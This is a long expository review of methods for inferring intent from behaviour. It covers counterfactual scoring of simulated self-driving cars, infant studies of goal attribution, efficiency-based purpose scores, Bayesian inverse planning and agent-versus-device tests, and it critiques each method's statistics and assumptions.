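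The scope also rises oddly. The figures in the table imply an average scope of about 0.36 for the first five scenarios and about 0.57 for each later batch, but batches drawn at random from the same ranges should have about the same average. The running average should then rise only because the actual trace, with a scope of 0.18, carries less weight as scenarios are added. A program that was more likely to select scenarios with more agency as it went along could produce this pattern. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for this kind of selection in general, but they describe the sampling in this experiment as uniform.

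Such a preference wouldn't be unfair to the car, because the scope of agency depends on the scenario and the comparison policies, not on the car's own policy. But the rise to 0.50 would then reflect both what the street is like and how well the program searched.

The method gives more weight to states where the agent had more influence within a trace, but it appears to take a plain average across traces. Suppose one scenario has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.2, and another has a scope of 0.8 and a quotient of 0.9. The plain average of the quotients is 0.55, which gives no verdict. Weighting by scope gives (0.02 + 0.72)/0.90 = 0.82, above the upper threshold. The reason for weighting states seems to apply equally to whole traces, and the paper doesn't explain why the method weights only states.

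The loop also ends as soon as the averages cross the thresholds, which can produce false findings of intent. Suppose a car's quotient averages 0.72 over all possible scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across scenarios. The average of five random scenarios will exceed the 0.75 threshold about one time in three, and each further batch is another chance to cross it by luck. If the scope is also high enough, the loop would sometimes produce a finding of intent for a car that doesn't meet the standard, and stop before collecting scenarios that might have reversed it. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance would avoid this. The risk looks small for the car in the experiment, since its quotient was above the threshold after one batch and kept rising.

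The accident that prompted the inquiry makes up one twenty-first of the average used for the verdict, so the finding is mostly about how this policy tends to behave in accidents of this kind.

### Three cars built for different purposes

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran two more policies through the same accident. They don't explain in the 2023 paper what any of the three policies was designed to do, but they do on their conference poster. One car tries to hit the pedestrian, one drives as fast as possible with very little concern for the pedestrian's safety, and one drives safely. According to the thesis, the hostile car tries to reach the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, while the reckless car ignores the pedestrian's position.

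| Car | Traces used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The verdicts can therefore be compared with known aims, and they match. The hostile car is the more interesting success because it was trying to reach a destination as well as hit the pedestrian. The graded measure still identified it, even though it was not simply maximising the probability of a collision.

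This result required counterfactual scenarios because the cars differed too little on the actual trace to be told apart with confidence. In a scenario where the agent had much more influence, the three cars differed clearly. Cano Córdoba and colleagues point out that even one such scenario can be enough to tell policies apart. According to the thesis, these scenarios arise with a shorter and less slippery stretch of road, a bolder pedestrian and no truck.

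The comparison also makes the hostile car's narrow margin less worrying. A scenario has the same scope of agency whichever car the investigator measures, so the different scopes in the table must come from the number and choice of scenarios. The loops for the hostile and cautious cars stopped once the average reached 0.5, while the loop for the reckless car ran to its limit and ended at 0.64. More scenarios would probably have raised the other two averages. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also plotted 100 scenarios for each car and read the plot as supporting the same conclusions.

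The reckless car's quotient, which settled at about 0.53, is harder to interpret. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it as weaker evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian, which may or may not be enough depending on the thresholds. With an upper threshold of 0.5, a car that ignores pedestrians would get the same verdict as one that tries to hit them. A fast driver's score depends on whether speed makes collisions more likely on that particular road, so a better test would use scenarios in which driving fast and hitting the pedestrian require different actions.

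Three matching verdicts are still a small test, and the same team built the cars, the accident and the comparison set and chose the thresholds. According to the thesis, the accident was made by hand, and the method does not require that the car under examination could have produced it. A trace counts as possible if only some action could have led from each state to the next. The cautious car's score of 0.14 reflects what it would do if placed at each point on a path to a collision, which it might never have taken by itself.

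None of the three cars was controlled by a trained neural network, although such networks are why people want a method like this. Cano Córdoba and colleagues list reinforcement learning agents in challenging applications as future work.

The thesis presents the agreement between the agents' designs and the verdicts on their intent as a demonstration. It suggests that a more thorough validation would ask people to judge the intentions of different agents and compare their answers with the measure. This would show whether the quotient matches people's ordinary judgements of intent, but those judgements can be wrong. Testing whether it recovers an agent's actual aim would require many agents trained towards known goals, preferably by people who had no part in choosing the thresholds.

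### Later work

The thesis reprints the case study with the same figures. No one seems to have published an independent replication or an application to a real system since 2023.

*The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) proposes five other ways to measure intent from behaviour, based on information theory. They include how far an agent's past actions predict its next one, whether it persists despite distracting cues, and whether it responds to combinations of events more than to any single event. None of the measures requires a target event or an optimal policy, and the paper's discussion of related work doesn't mention the crosswalk method.

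Because the measures do not specify a target event, they reveal little about what the agent intends. They might show that the hostile car acts intentionally without showing that it intends to hit anyone. Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no empirical validation yet. They predict how random, reflex and learning agents would score but have not run the comparison. The small crosswalk experiment goes further towards empirical validation.

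### One agent at a time

Treating everyone except the car as part of the environment works only if the probabilities describing their behaviour are accurate. Those probabilities are harder to get right when the others may be accomplices.

Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian from opposite sides. If both accelerate, the probability of a collision is 0.9. Otherwise the pedestrian can usually get away, and the probability is 0.1. An investigator studying one car has to assign probabilities to the other's behaviour. If she assumes the other is an ordinary driver who accelerates one time in ten, the car under study can raise the probability of a collision only from 0.10 to 0.18. Its scope of agency is 0.08, which is too small for a verdict. If she knows that the other car always accelerates, the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the scope is 0.8. If she analyses each car in turn this way, she could find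 no evidence against either car or strong evidence against both, depending on what she assumes about the other.

She could instead treat the pair as a single agent that chooses both actions at once. Two cars that both accelerate would then have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.8, but two strangers who were both in a hurry would get the same values. To show that the cars shared an intention, she would also need evidence that they were acting together, for example that one would give up if the other dropped out. She would have to measure how each car's policy responds to changes in the other's, which a model with a single decision-maker cannot represent.

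Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave shared intentions to a future multi-agent version of the method. They also set aside the "problem of many hands" of dividing moral responsibility among the members of a large group, and "responsibility voids", in which a group should answer for an outcome that no individual member intended.

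## Efficient action as a sufficient sign of purpose

Computing the intention quotient requires naming a target event first. Someone watching a stranger cross a station hall has no target event in mind and can't test how the stranger would act in other scenarios, yet can often easily tell that he is heading somewhere. One explanation is that observers notice how economically he moves. On the strongest version of this view, efficient action is enough to show that an agent has a purpose, even before anyone knows what it is.

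### The principle of rational action

The idea comes from research on infants. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states a "principle of rational action". According to this principle, an observer can explain an action by a goal if, and only if, the action looks like "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the circumstances allow. The explanation relates the action, the goal state, and the physical constraints on the agent.

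None of the three is a mental state. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by what comes after it, and the answer works if crossing is a sensible way of getting there. "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire that the chicken had beforehand, but people judge that answer on the same grounds. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants begin with explanations of the first kind and only later add beliefs and desires. The two kinds of explanation agree as long as the agent's beliefs are true.

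### A detour with and without an obstacle

In a habituation experiment, researchers show infants the same event until they lose interest, then change something and measure how long they look. Longer looking suggests that the infants didn't expect what they saw. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. They then removed the rectangle. In one test event the small circle made the same jump, although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

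The infants looked longer at the jump than at the straight path. If they had merely got used to the jump, they should have done the opposite, because the straight path was the new movement. Jumping was the shortest way to the large circle when the rectangle was in place, but it wasted effort when the rectangle was gone. Csibra and Gergely report the same result for 9-month-olds.

Gergely and colleagues had argued that a convincing test must show that infants expect the most rational action in a new situation, and this test does. They concluded that infants take the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely drew the weaker conclusion that infants need not attribute any mental state to the circle.

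A rival account, which Csibra (2003) discusses in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, holds that infants rely on cues in the motion itself. A circle that starts moving without a push may simply look alive. Csibra and Gergely answer that when they removed every such cue from the animation, infants responded similarly.

When an agent goes round a wall to reach an object, infants may attribute a goal to it because the route is efficient or because the agent seems to have chosen that object. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) describes a test that separates these explanations by making the agent go much further round the wall than it needs to. If infants respond to the choice of object, they should attribute a goal as readily when the route is wasteful as when it is short. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*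 (2016), a review, concludes from several later studies that inefficient movement may stop infants of 7 to 12 months from seeing an action as directed at a goal. In another study it covers, infants of 6 to 8 months looked longer when someone moved objects aside unnecessarily before reaching for a goal than when an arm bent round an obstacle in an anatomically impossible way.

*Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* (2022) extends the idea to pairs of agents. Infants watched one agent push a ball through a gap in a wall and a second agent push it to its final position, and they expected the two to keep their combined effort low. *Sharing the World* (2025) still accepts the original detour finding and takes it to show that infants assume the same obstacles constrain everyone.

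A related finding has held up less well. In 2002, Gergely and two other colleagues reported that 14-month-olds copied an adult's unusual action if the adult had chosen it freely, but not if circumstances had forced it. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surrounding objects were and got the opposite pattern. They think distraction explains the original result better than a grasp of rational action. Their criticism applies to studies of imitation, not to the detour experiment, in which infants only watched.

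All these experiments are about how observers interpret movement. The small circle was an animation with no goal of its own, so an infant who attributed a goal to it was mistaken, however efficiently it moved.

### Acts that children had only seen fail

In the animation, the small circle always reached the large one. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, asked whether 18-month-olds could recognise a purpose that an adult never achieved. He gave 40 children five toys made for the study: a dumbbell that came apart, a box with a buzzer and a stick to press its button, a loop that fitted over a prong, beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post.

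Each group of ten children saw something different. An adult repeated each demonstration three times, without commenting or showing any facial sign of failure, and the child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

| What the adult did | Average number of target acts by the child (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| completed the act | 3.8 |
| tried and failed | 4.0 |
| handled the toy in some other way | 1.0 |
| did not demonstrate anything | 1.2 |

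Children who had seen only failed attempts at the act did as well as those who had seen it completed. They produced the act without fumbling, in about five seconds. The other group took about four seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Eight of the ten children who had seen only failures managed the act with the first toy. Both groups had the most trouble with the square, apparently because it was hard to fit over the post with small hands.

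A second experiment tested 60 children with the dumbbell. Half saw a person's hands pull at the ends and slip off, and half saw mechanical pincers make closely matched movements. Both displays held the children's attention, but 60% of those who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine.

This is a problem for the claim that efficient movement is enough, since the path was nearly the same but the children responded differently. Children may see a goal in a machine's movements without wanting to copy it. But Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds interpret people, and not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

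As Meltzoff mentions in a footnote, the adult's aim was to look as if he was trying to pull the dumbbell apart. The children correctly identified the goal his movements suggested, even though he didn't have that goal.

### A score that does not need a goal

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013) turn the principle into a calculation in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*. They separate detecting whether a sequence of actions has any purpose from predicting what that purpose is, and hypothesise that efficiency is a sufficient sign of purpose in many settings.

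*Distinguishing Between Intentional and Unintentional Sequences of Actions* (Bonchek Dokow, Kaminka and Domshlak, 2009), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, made a different claim: that intentional action is "necessarily efficient". If that is true, an observer can rule out a purpose when the action is inefficient for it, as in the strict test of Cano Córdoba and colleagues. The later paper adds that efficiency can establish a purpose, and an observer needs this second claim to infer an intention from an efficient path.

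The difficulty is how to measure efficiency towards an unknown goal. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka measure progress away from the starting point instead. Write the observed states as *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. For each state, compute *d*ᵢ, the length of the shortest possible route from *s*₀ to *s*ᵢ, whatever route the agent really took. Then count the steps at which this distance grew, and divide by the number of steps:

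*t* = (number of steps with *d*ᵢ > *d*ᵢ₋₁) / *n*.

An agent that takes a shortest route to a distant goal gets further from its start with every step, so it scores 1, while an agent with no destination drifts back and forth and scores less.

Suppose that two people cross a tiled floor, one tile at a time and never diagonally, starting from tile (0,0):

| Step | Direct walker | Shortest distance from start | Wandering walker | Shortest distance from start |
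|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2,0) | 2 | (1,1) | 2 |
| 3 | (2,1) | 3 | (0,1) | 1 |
| 4 | (3,1) | 4 | (0,2) | 2 |
| 5 | (3,2) | 5 | (1,2) | 3 |
| 6 | (4,2) | 6 | (1,1) | 2 |

The direct walker's distance grows at all six steps, which gives 6/6 = 1. The wanderer's distance grows at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives 4/6, or about 0.67.

On an open floor like this one, every step changes the distance by exactly 1. If *u* of the *n* steps increase it, the final distance is *d*ₙ = *u* − (*n* − *u*), and therefore

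*t* = *u*/*n* = ½(1 + *d*ₙ/*n*).

The score then depends only on the walker's final distance from the start and the number of steps taken. The score can't fall below 0.5 as long as the walker keeps moving. A woman who walks ten tiles to a cupboard and ten tiles back scores 0.5, the same as someone who wanders for twenty steps and happens to finish where he began.

A short path can also look efficient by luck. On this floor, a walker who chooses each step at random gets a perfect score 44% of the time over three steps and about 6% of the time over six. Efficiency can therefore be a sufficient sign of purpose only if the observer watches for long enough.

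### Comparing the score with what people saw

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka recreated two of Meltzoff's toys on an 8-by-8 grid. Grasping and releasing count as steps there, and a planning program works out the shortest sequence of actions from the start to each state. Some demonstrations had several versions:

| Demonstration | Score, dumbbell | Score, loop and prong |
|---|---|---|
| completed act | 1.00 | 1.00 |
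| failed attempt | 0.83, 0.92 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| other handling | 0.83 | 0.78, 0.78, 1.00 |
| random movement | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| no movement | 0 | 0 |

The failed attempts score high, as they should if the adult seemed to be trying. But pushing the dumbbell's ends inwards, which Meltzoff used as a control, scores as high as one of the failed attempts to pull it apart. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka reply that the children saw a purpose in the control actions too, but a different one. Meltzoff's figures support this, since nine of the ten children in that group copied at least one control action, compared with two of the thirty others. The random sequences are then the only aimless movement in the comparison, but Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka made those up themselves, and none of Meltzoff's children saw them.

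Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka also tried the score on surveillance videos of people in the lobby of a French research institute. Asking viewers to rate the strength of a person's intention had failed in pilot tests, because some viewers gave high ratings to people who were wandering around, explaining that these people clearly intended to pass the time. In the experiment, 12 viewers instead completed the sentence "the person intends to…" for each clip. Coders reduced each answer to a verb and a noun, and the researchers measured how much the answers varied, expecting them to agree if a person's purpose was clear.

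Over 11 clips, the efficiency score had a correlation of −0.685 with disagreement among viewers (reported *p* = 0.0096), so viewers tended to agree more about people who moved more efficiently. Nearly all of this correlation comes from two clips, one of a person walking straight across the lobby (score 0.86) and one of someone browsing while waiting (0.09). The published figures for the other nine clips give a correlation of about −0.08. The score distinguishes obvious purpose from obvious idling, but there is little evidence here that it can rank the people in between.

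One clip shows a person who walks to a cash machine, stands there and leaves. Most people would call this purposeful, but the whole clip scores 0.37, below the cutoff of 0.5 that Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka apply to a similar clip. They suggest splitting such sequences into subgoals wherever the trend of the score changes. The walk to the machine then scores 0.65 and the walk away 0.68, but the time at the machine scores only 0.04, because the data include the person's position but not what he does with his hands. The splitting also wrongly found a subgoal in one clip and missed a sharp turn in another.

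### Guessing the goal from part of a path

Most of the people in the study took part in a different experiment, on predicting the goal once an observer has concluded that there is one. For each candidate goal *g*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka compare the shortest route from the start with the route the agent would end up taking if it now went directly to *g*:

*r*(*g*) = dist(*s*₀, *g*) / (distance travelled so far + dist(*s*ₙ, *g*)).

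Suppose a walker on the tiled floor has gone from (0,0) to (3,0). A door at (6,0) was six steps from the start, and the walker would reach it in 3 + 3 = 6 steps, so the ratio is 1. A window at (0,4) was four steps from the start but would take 3 + 7 = 10 steps in total, so its ratio is 0.4 and the door is the better guess.

About 140 computer science students first dragged a grey shape to whatever position beside a black shape seemed natural. They then watched the beginning of a movement, supposedly made by another student, and completed it. The path they saw outweighed their initial expectations. For one pair of shapes, 86% first chose one position and 11% another, but after seeing the start of a path that led slightly more directly to the second position, 65% chose the second.

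There were 14 partial paths, and Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka compared three ways of predicting the students' most common answer:

| Rule | Correct predictions out of 14 |
|---|---|
| goal with the highest efficiency ratio | 13 |
| goal nearest to where the movement stopped | 5 |
| position most students had originally found natural | 3 |

In three of the 13 successes, the students' favourite had tied with one or two other goals, so the ratio alone picked it out in ten cases. The single failure was a position that nobody had chosen in the first part, and which the program therefore didn't consider. The ratio also predicts the order of people's choices much better than their strength. On one path, two goals scored 0.999 and 0.973, and 91% of students chose the first and 2% the second. (Bayesian models of goal inference deal with this by giving each goal a probability.)

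These results support using efficiency to infer which goal someone has. But the instructions told the students that another student had been placing the shape somewhere, so they already had good reason to think there was a goal. Only the 12 video viewers provided evidence on whether efficiency reveals that a purpose exists.

### Purposes outside the measure

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka restrict their claim to actions meant to bring about some final state of the world. This excludes dancing, where the movement itself is the point, and waving goodbye, where the hand moves away from its starting position and back again. They also exclude goals of keeping things as they are. A guard who stands at his post all night scores 0. A person following another at a fixed distance may score high if the person in front walks purposefully, but the method will never identify "keep the distance" as the aim.

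They assume that the agent's beliefs are true. Physical obstacles are easier to handle, since the shortest route can simply go round them.

The observer must also know which actions were available to the agent. Someone drawing a circle freehand looks inefficient if a circular stamp was available. Someone wiping a whiteboard moves back and forth, which is a wasteful way to cross the board but a good way to cover all of it. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka point out that the right comparison is the shortest path that covers the whole surface. But the observer can choose that comparison only after guessing that the person is wiping the board, so the method loses the advantage of not needing a goal.

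A ball rolling downhill would score 1 because it gets steadily further from where it started, even though it has no intentions. So Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka have the observer first decide whether the thing is capable of intentions. They support this step with evidence including Meltzoff's pincers and a finding that 12-month-olds attribute intentions to a mechanical claw, while 9-month-olds do so only after seeing a human hand operate it. Efficiency is therefore a sufficient sign of purpose only in agents already judged capable of intentions. The score cannot settle whether a self-driving car is capable of them, which may be the point in dispute.

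### Efficiency or outcome

Observers might judge an agent by its outcome as well as its efficiency. *Attributed Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis (Kryven, 2018), separates the two by showing people agents that search a maze for a hidden goal. Two agents both make the best choice at every turn, but only one is lucky and finds the goal quickly. Observers who care about efficiency should rate them alike, and observers who care about the outcome should prefer the lucky one.

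Kryven asked people to rate agents' intelligence, not their intent, and every agent was looking for the goal. The experiments can't show whether efficient movement makes people see a purpose, or how people judge side effects. But across five experiments, when an agent's efficiency didn't match its outcome, most people's ratings followed efficiency and a minority's followed outcome.

Observers who were better at planning their own routes through the mazes gave more weight to efficiency, while weaker planners were more likely to judge by the outcome. This fits Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka's view that recognising intentions depends on being able to plan, since someone who can't work out the best route can't tell how close an agent came to taking it.

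## Optimality weighed against rival explanations

A walker who picks each of three steps at random gets a perfect efficiency score 44% of the time. Behaviour can therefore fit a goal very well and still be common among agents that don't have the goal. For this reason, another view of the evidence gives optimality no weight of its own and measures how much more likely the behaviour is if the agent had the goal than if something else explains it.

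### One right choice and ten right choices

Suppose an event happens only if an agent makes the right choice at each of *n* two-way decisions. An agent that always chooses right makes the event certain, so P_agent and P_max are both 1. A single wrong choice prevents the event, so P_min is 0. The intention quotient and the scope of agency are therefore both 1, whether *n* is 1 or 10.

An agent that tossed a coin each time would make the same choices with probability 1/2ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed behaviour on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another, so here it is 2ⁿ. To turn this into a probability of intent, the investigator also needs a prior, which is the probability she gave to intent before she saw the behaviour. By Bayes' rule, her new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a prior of 0.001, she starts at odds of 1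 to 999:

| Right choices | Intention quotient | Likelihood ratio | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.999 |

Every row counts as "evidence of intentional behaviour" under the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues. They defend the quotient partly on the ground that a random policy would seldom get many decisions right, but neither the quotient nor the scope of agency depends on how many decisions there were. The crosswalk car that accelerates in both states has a quotient of 1, but a driver tossing coins would do the same one time in four, so this behaviour raises a prior of 0.001 only to 0.004.

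The two measures can also disagree the other way. Suppose an agent aims at the event but slips at random one time in ten, and this time gets all ten decisions right. Its policy has a quotient of 0.59 over the trace, which is too low for a verdict. But the ten right choices had a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is 357 times their probability under coin-tossing. This raises the probability of intent from a prior of 0.001 to 0.26.

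Coin-tossing is usually a weak rival explanation, though. Suppose the right choice is always to turn left, and the rival explanation is an agent that turns the same way at every junction out of habit. Half of such agents turn left, so the chance that one makes all the right choices is 1/2, however many junctions there are. Ten right choices are therefore no stronger evidence against this explanation than one. The figure of 1,024 assumes that the ten decisions are independent, but a trained network's choices in ten similar situations may be closer to a single habit.

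### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply Bayes' rule to several possible goals at once. They first model how an agent with a given goal would plan, then work backwards from its actions to the goals that could have produced them. The model allows for mistakes. In state *s*, an agent with goal *g* chooses action *a* with probability

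*P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(β · *Q*_g(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*_g(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action to an agent with that goal. In their mazes, this is minus the expected cost of taking the action and then going on to the goal. The number β sets how reliably the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of a goal, given the actions, is then

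*P*(*g* | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | *g*) · *P*(*g*).

Both equations appear in an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*.

The walker on the tiled floor starts at (0,0) and takes three steps east, to (3,0). There is a door at (6,0) and a window at (0,4). He can move in four directions, each step has a reward of −1, and β is 1. If he wants the door, each step east has a probability of 0.71. If he wants the window, the first step east has a probability of 0.10, and the next two have 0.06 each, because by then both north and west would bring him closer. The probability of all three steps is therefore 0.36 if he wants the door and 0.00034 if he wants the window, a likelihood ratio of about 1,050.

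If people in this room go to the window nine times out of ten, the probability that he wants the door is still 0.99. If he walks more erratically, with β at 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls to about 34 and the probability to 0.79. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka's efficiency ratio would be 1 for the door and 0.4 for the window in both cases, because it doesn't account for how erratic people are or where they usually go.

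### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared their equations with people's judgements in three experiments. Participants watched a dot move through simple grid mazes and were told it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations with three marked goals. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw the whole path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point.

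The researchers tested four models. One assumes a single fixed goal, one lets the goal change along the way, and one allows the alien to visit a subgoal first. The last is a simple rule of thumb that looks only at the most recent movement. These are their correlations with people's average judgements, after a correction for overfitting:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
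|---|---|---|---|
| fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| most recent movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does nearly as well as the best model in the first column because most of the paths pointed clearly at one goal. It fails where the alien had passed up a shortcut. In some mazes, the quickest way to the lower goal was through a gap in the middle wall. When an alien walked round the wall instead, people thought the lower goal less likely. They still rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely at a point where the alien's latest steps suited both goals equally. The same walk round a solid wall was not evidence against the lower goal. Whether an action is evidence for a goal depends partly on what the agent could have done instead, which is also why the intention quotient compares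 policies.

The third experiment addresses a problem with explaining behaviour by goals, which is that any path is optimal given enough subgoals. A zigzag walk home, for example, is the shortest route that passes through each of its turning points. Inverse planning limits this problem through the prior. There are many more ways to have a subgoal than to have none, so each particular subgoal starts with a low probability, and the path has to fit it much better than it fits having no subgoal. People in the experiment inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was long, and when several journeys from different places passed through the same spot.

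The earlier paper had found a similar build-up of evidence when 16 people watched a mouse run to cheese. One set of four runs was consistent with a mouse that always took a fairly direct route, and the other with a mouse that first ran to a particular spot in the middle of the box. The first run was the same in both sets, and after seeing it, people expected a direct route next time. Those who saw the second set became more confident with each further run that the mouse would take the detour.

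High correlations with human judgement show that people reason roughly in this way, at least about dots in mazes. They don't show that the inferred goals are true, because the aliens were animations. The participants also knew from the instructions that they were watching an intelligent agent, so they never had to judge whether it had a goal at all.

The fits also relied on choosing β afterwards to match people's answers. The best-fitting values for the most successful models were 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues give sensible reasons for the differences, such as less erratic paths in the third experiment, and a fairly wide range of values would have fit nearly as well. An investigator has no such answers to tune β against, and halving it can cut the likelihood ratio by a factor of 30, as in the walker's case.

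### Two plans for every goal

Calculating the value of every action in every state takes a lot of computation in a large world. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid this by using an ordinary classical planner, a program that looks for a low-cost sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. They run it twice for each candidate goal, once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes what the observer saw and once to find the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. The difference in cost determines how likely the observations are if the agent has that goal. Combining these likelihoods with priors gives each goal a probability.

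Suppose an observer knows that the walker started at (0,0) and sees him pass through (3,0), but misses the rest. Add a desk at (6,3) to the candidates:

| Goal | Cheapest plan through (3,0) | Cheapest plan avoiding (3,0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| door at (6,0) | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| desk at (6,3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| window at (0,4) | 10 | 4 | +6 |

A standard way to turn such a difference Δ into a probability is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). With β = 1, this gives 0.88 for the door, 0.50 for the desk and 0.002 for the window. If the three goals were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now about 0.64, 0.36 and 0.002.

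The efficiency ratio can't distinguish the door from the desk, because the walker is on a shortest route to both and scores 1 for each. But anyone going to the door must pass through (3,0) or take two extra steps, while the desk has many equally short routes, so someone going there could easily have taken another. Seeing the walker at (3,0) therefore favours the door, since optimal behaviour is stronger evidence for a goal when there are fewer optimal ways to reach it.

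Ramírez and Geffner's previous method kept only the goals for which the observations fitted an optimal plan. Like the strict test of intent, it rejected a goal after a single wasted step. Measuring the cost difference removes that weakness, and the observer doesn't need to see every action. The new method assumes that each action has one certain effect and that both the agent and observer know the full starting situation. The first assumption fails if a road is slippery, and the second may fail if the agent or observer doesn't know about a parked truck.

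### Agents against devices

All of these methods choose among candidate goals and assume that the system has one. If "reach the bottom" were a candidate, inverse planning would assign that goal to a ball rolling downhill with high confidence. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests this assumption by comparing the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which chooses actions to achieve something, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which simply responds to its inputs by some rule.

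The idea comes from Dennett, who holds that people explain some things by physics and others by beliefs and desires, depending on which works better. Newton's laws predict the parabola of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its millions of weights. The car's neural network is a similar case. It maps sensor readings to actions, but that alone doesn't make it a device in the sense of something better explained by its mechanism than by a goal.

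Each hypothesis is really a large family. *M*_d is the average probability of the observed actions over all the devices considered, weighted by their priors, and *M*_g is the same average over all the agents. With a prior of one half for each family,

*P*(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move, which makes 24 possible situations, and it has some probability of taking each action in each situation. An agent wants one of the four balloons, and takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If an agent has one best action at each of *T* steps and always takes it, the average probability of its path is 1/(*T* + 1). A faultless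 ten-step path therefore has a probability of 1/11 given the right balloon, and at least 1/44 when the prior is split equally among the four balloons. Choosing at random among four directions would produce that path about once in a million tries.

The researchers steered the system along six kinds of path. The figures below are the negative natural logarithms of each path's probability under each explanation, so a lower figure means a better fit. A difference of 7 means one explanation makes the path about 1,100 times as likely as the other does.

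| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

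The third row shows that inefficient behaviour can be stronger evidence of purpose than efficient behaviour. The system wasted 30 steps, yet the evidence for an agent is about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the system that went straight to its balloon. The wasteful path is longer and the balloon is harder to reach, so the path contains many more choices that a simple reaction rule fails to predict. Orseau and colleagues similarly say that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the poor route.

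Other rows show how much depends on which explanations are on the list. The system that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to change their minds in that test. With one fixed goal, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device explanation wins easily. The wall-following system might be an agent that wants to avoid walls, but no agent on the list had that goal. (Orseau and colleagues argue that the description "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is simple enough to make the goal unnecessary.)

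The last row gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. But its moves were random, and choosing each of the 100 moves evenly from four directions gives a figure of 138.6, which is better than the figure for either the agent or the device explanation. The method has to divide the probability between agents and devices even when neither explains the moves well. An investigator who considered only murder and careful driving would have the same problem.

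For a general version, Orseau and colleagues propose to include every device that a computer program can describe, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. This creates a difficulty, because one such program is a planner with a goal written into it. The device family can then imitate any agent, with a fixed penalty for the bits needed to describe the planner, so behaviour can never favour the agent explanation by more than that penalty. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. What counts as an agent would then depend on how heavily the observer penalises program length and running time. They accept this, and the paper's subtitle describes its definition as "relative".

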